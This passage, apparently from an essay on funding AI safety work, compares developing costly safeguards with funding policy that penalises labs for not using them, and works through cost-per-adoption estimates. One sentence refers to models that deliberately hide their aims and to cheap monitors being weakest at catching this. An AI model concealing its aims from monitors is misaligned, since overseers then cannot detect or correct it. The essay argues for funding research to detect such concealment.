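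An expensive method can also be worth developing before anyone is willing to use it. After an accident, a lab may suddenly accept a much higher overhead, as OpenAI did, but it can adopt only methods that already exist. Google could respond to Spectre within months because the development of Site Isolation was already well advanced. Someone also has to build a first version of a method before anyone can make it cheaper, as Anthropic did with its classifiers.

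The argument has limits, because hardly anyone used the memory defences that doubled a program's running time, except in testing. A funder who backs an expensive method should be able to explain either how its cost could fall or what event would make a lab pay for it. Research on detecting a model that deliberately hides its aims probably meets both conditions. Today's cheap monitors are weakest at detecting this, and a single public case could change how much labs will spend.

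### Spending on policy instead

The same money could go towards laws and agreements that make labs willing to pay more. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, for example by providing independent evaluators. Most of its grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million.

In the earlier example of ten labs, the safeguard has 5% overhead. Introducing the penalty would lead four more labs to adopt it, and so would cutting the overhead to 1%. Suppose $10 million of policy work has a 10% chance of bringing about the penalty, and $2 million of engineering has a 50% chance of achieving the cut. The policy work would then cost $25 million per expected additional lab, and the engineering would cost $1 million.

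But a law can cover many safeguards at once. If the penalty applied to ten similar safeguards, the policy work would cost $2.5 million per additional adoption. If its chance of success were also 25% instead of 10%, it would cost the same per adoption as the engineering. Nobody can estimate such chances well. They probably vary a lot from year to year and are higher after an incident or an election.

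A penalty for not using a safety tool and a lower cost for the tool can substitute for each other in getting labs to adopt it. A funder who expects a strict law soon should therefore expect making the tool cheaper to have less effect, unless lawmakers are waiting for the cheaper tool before they pass the law.
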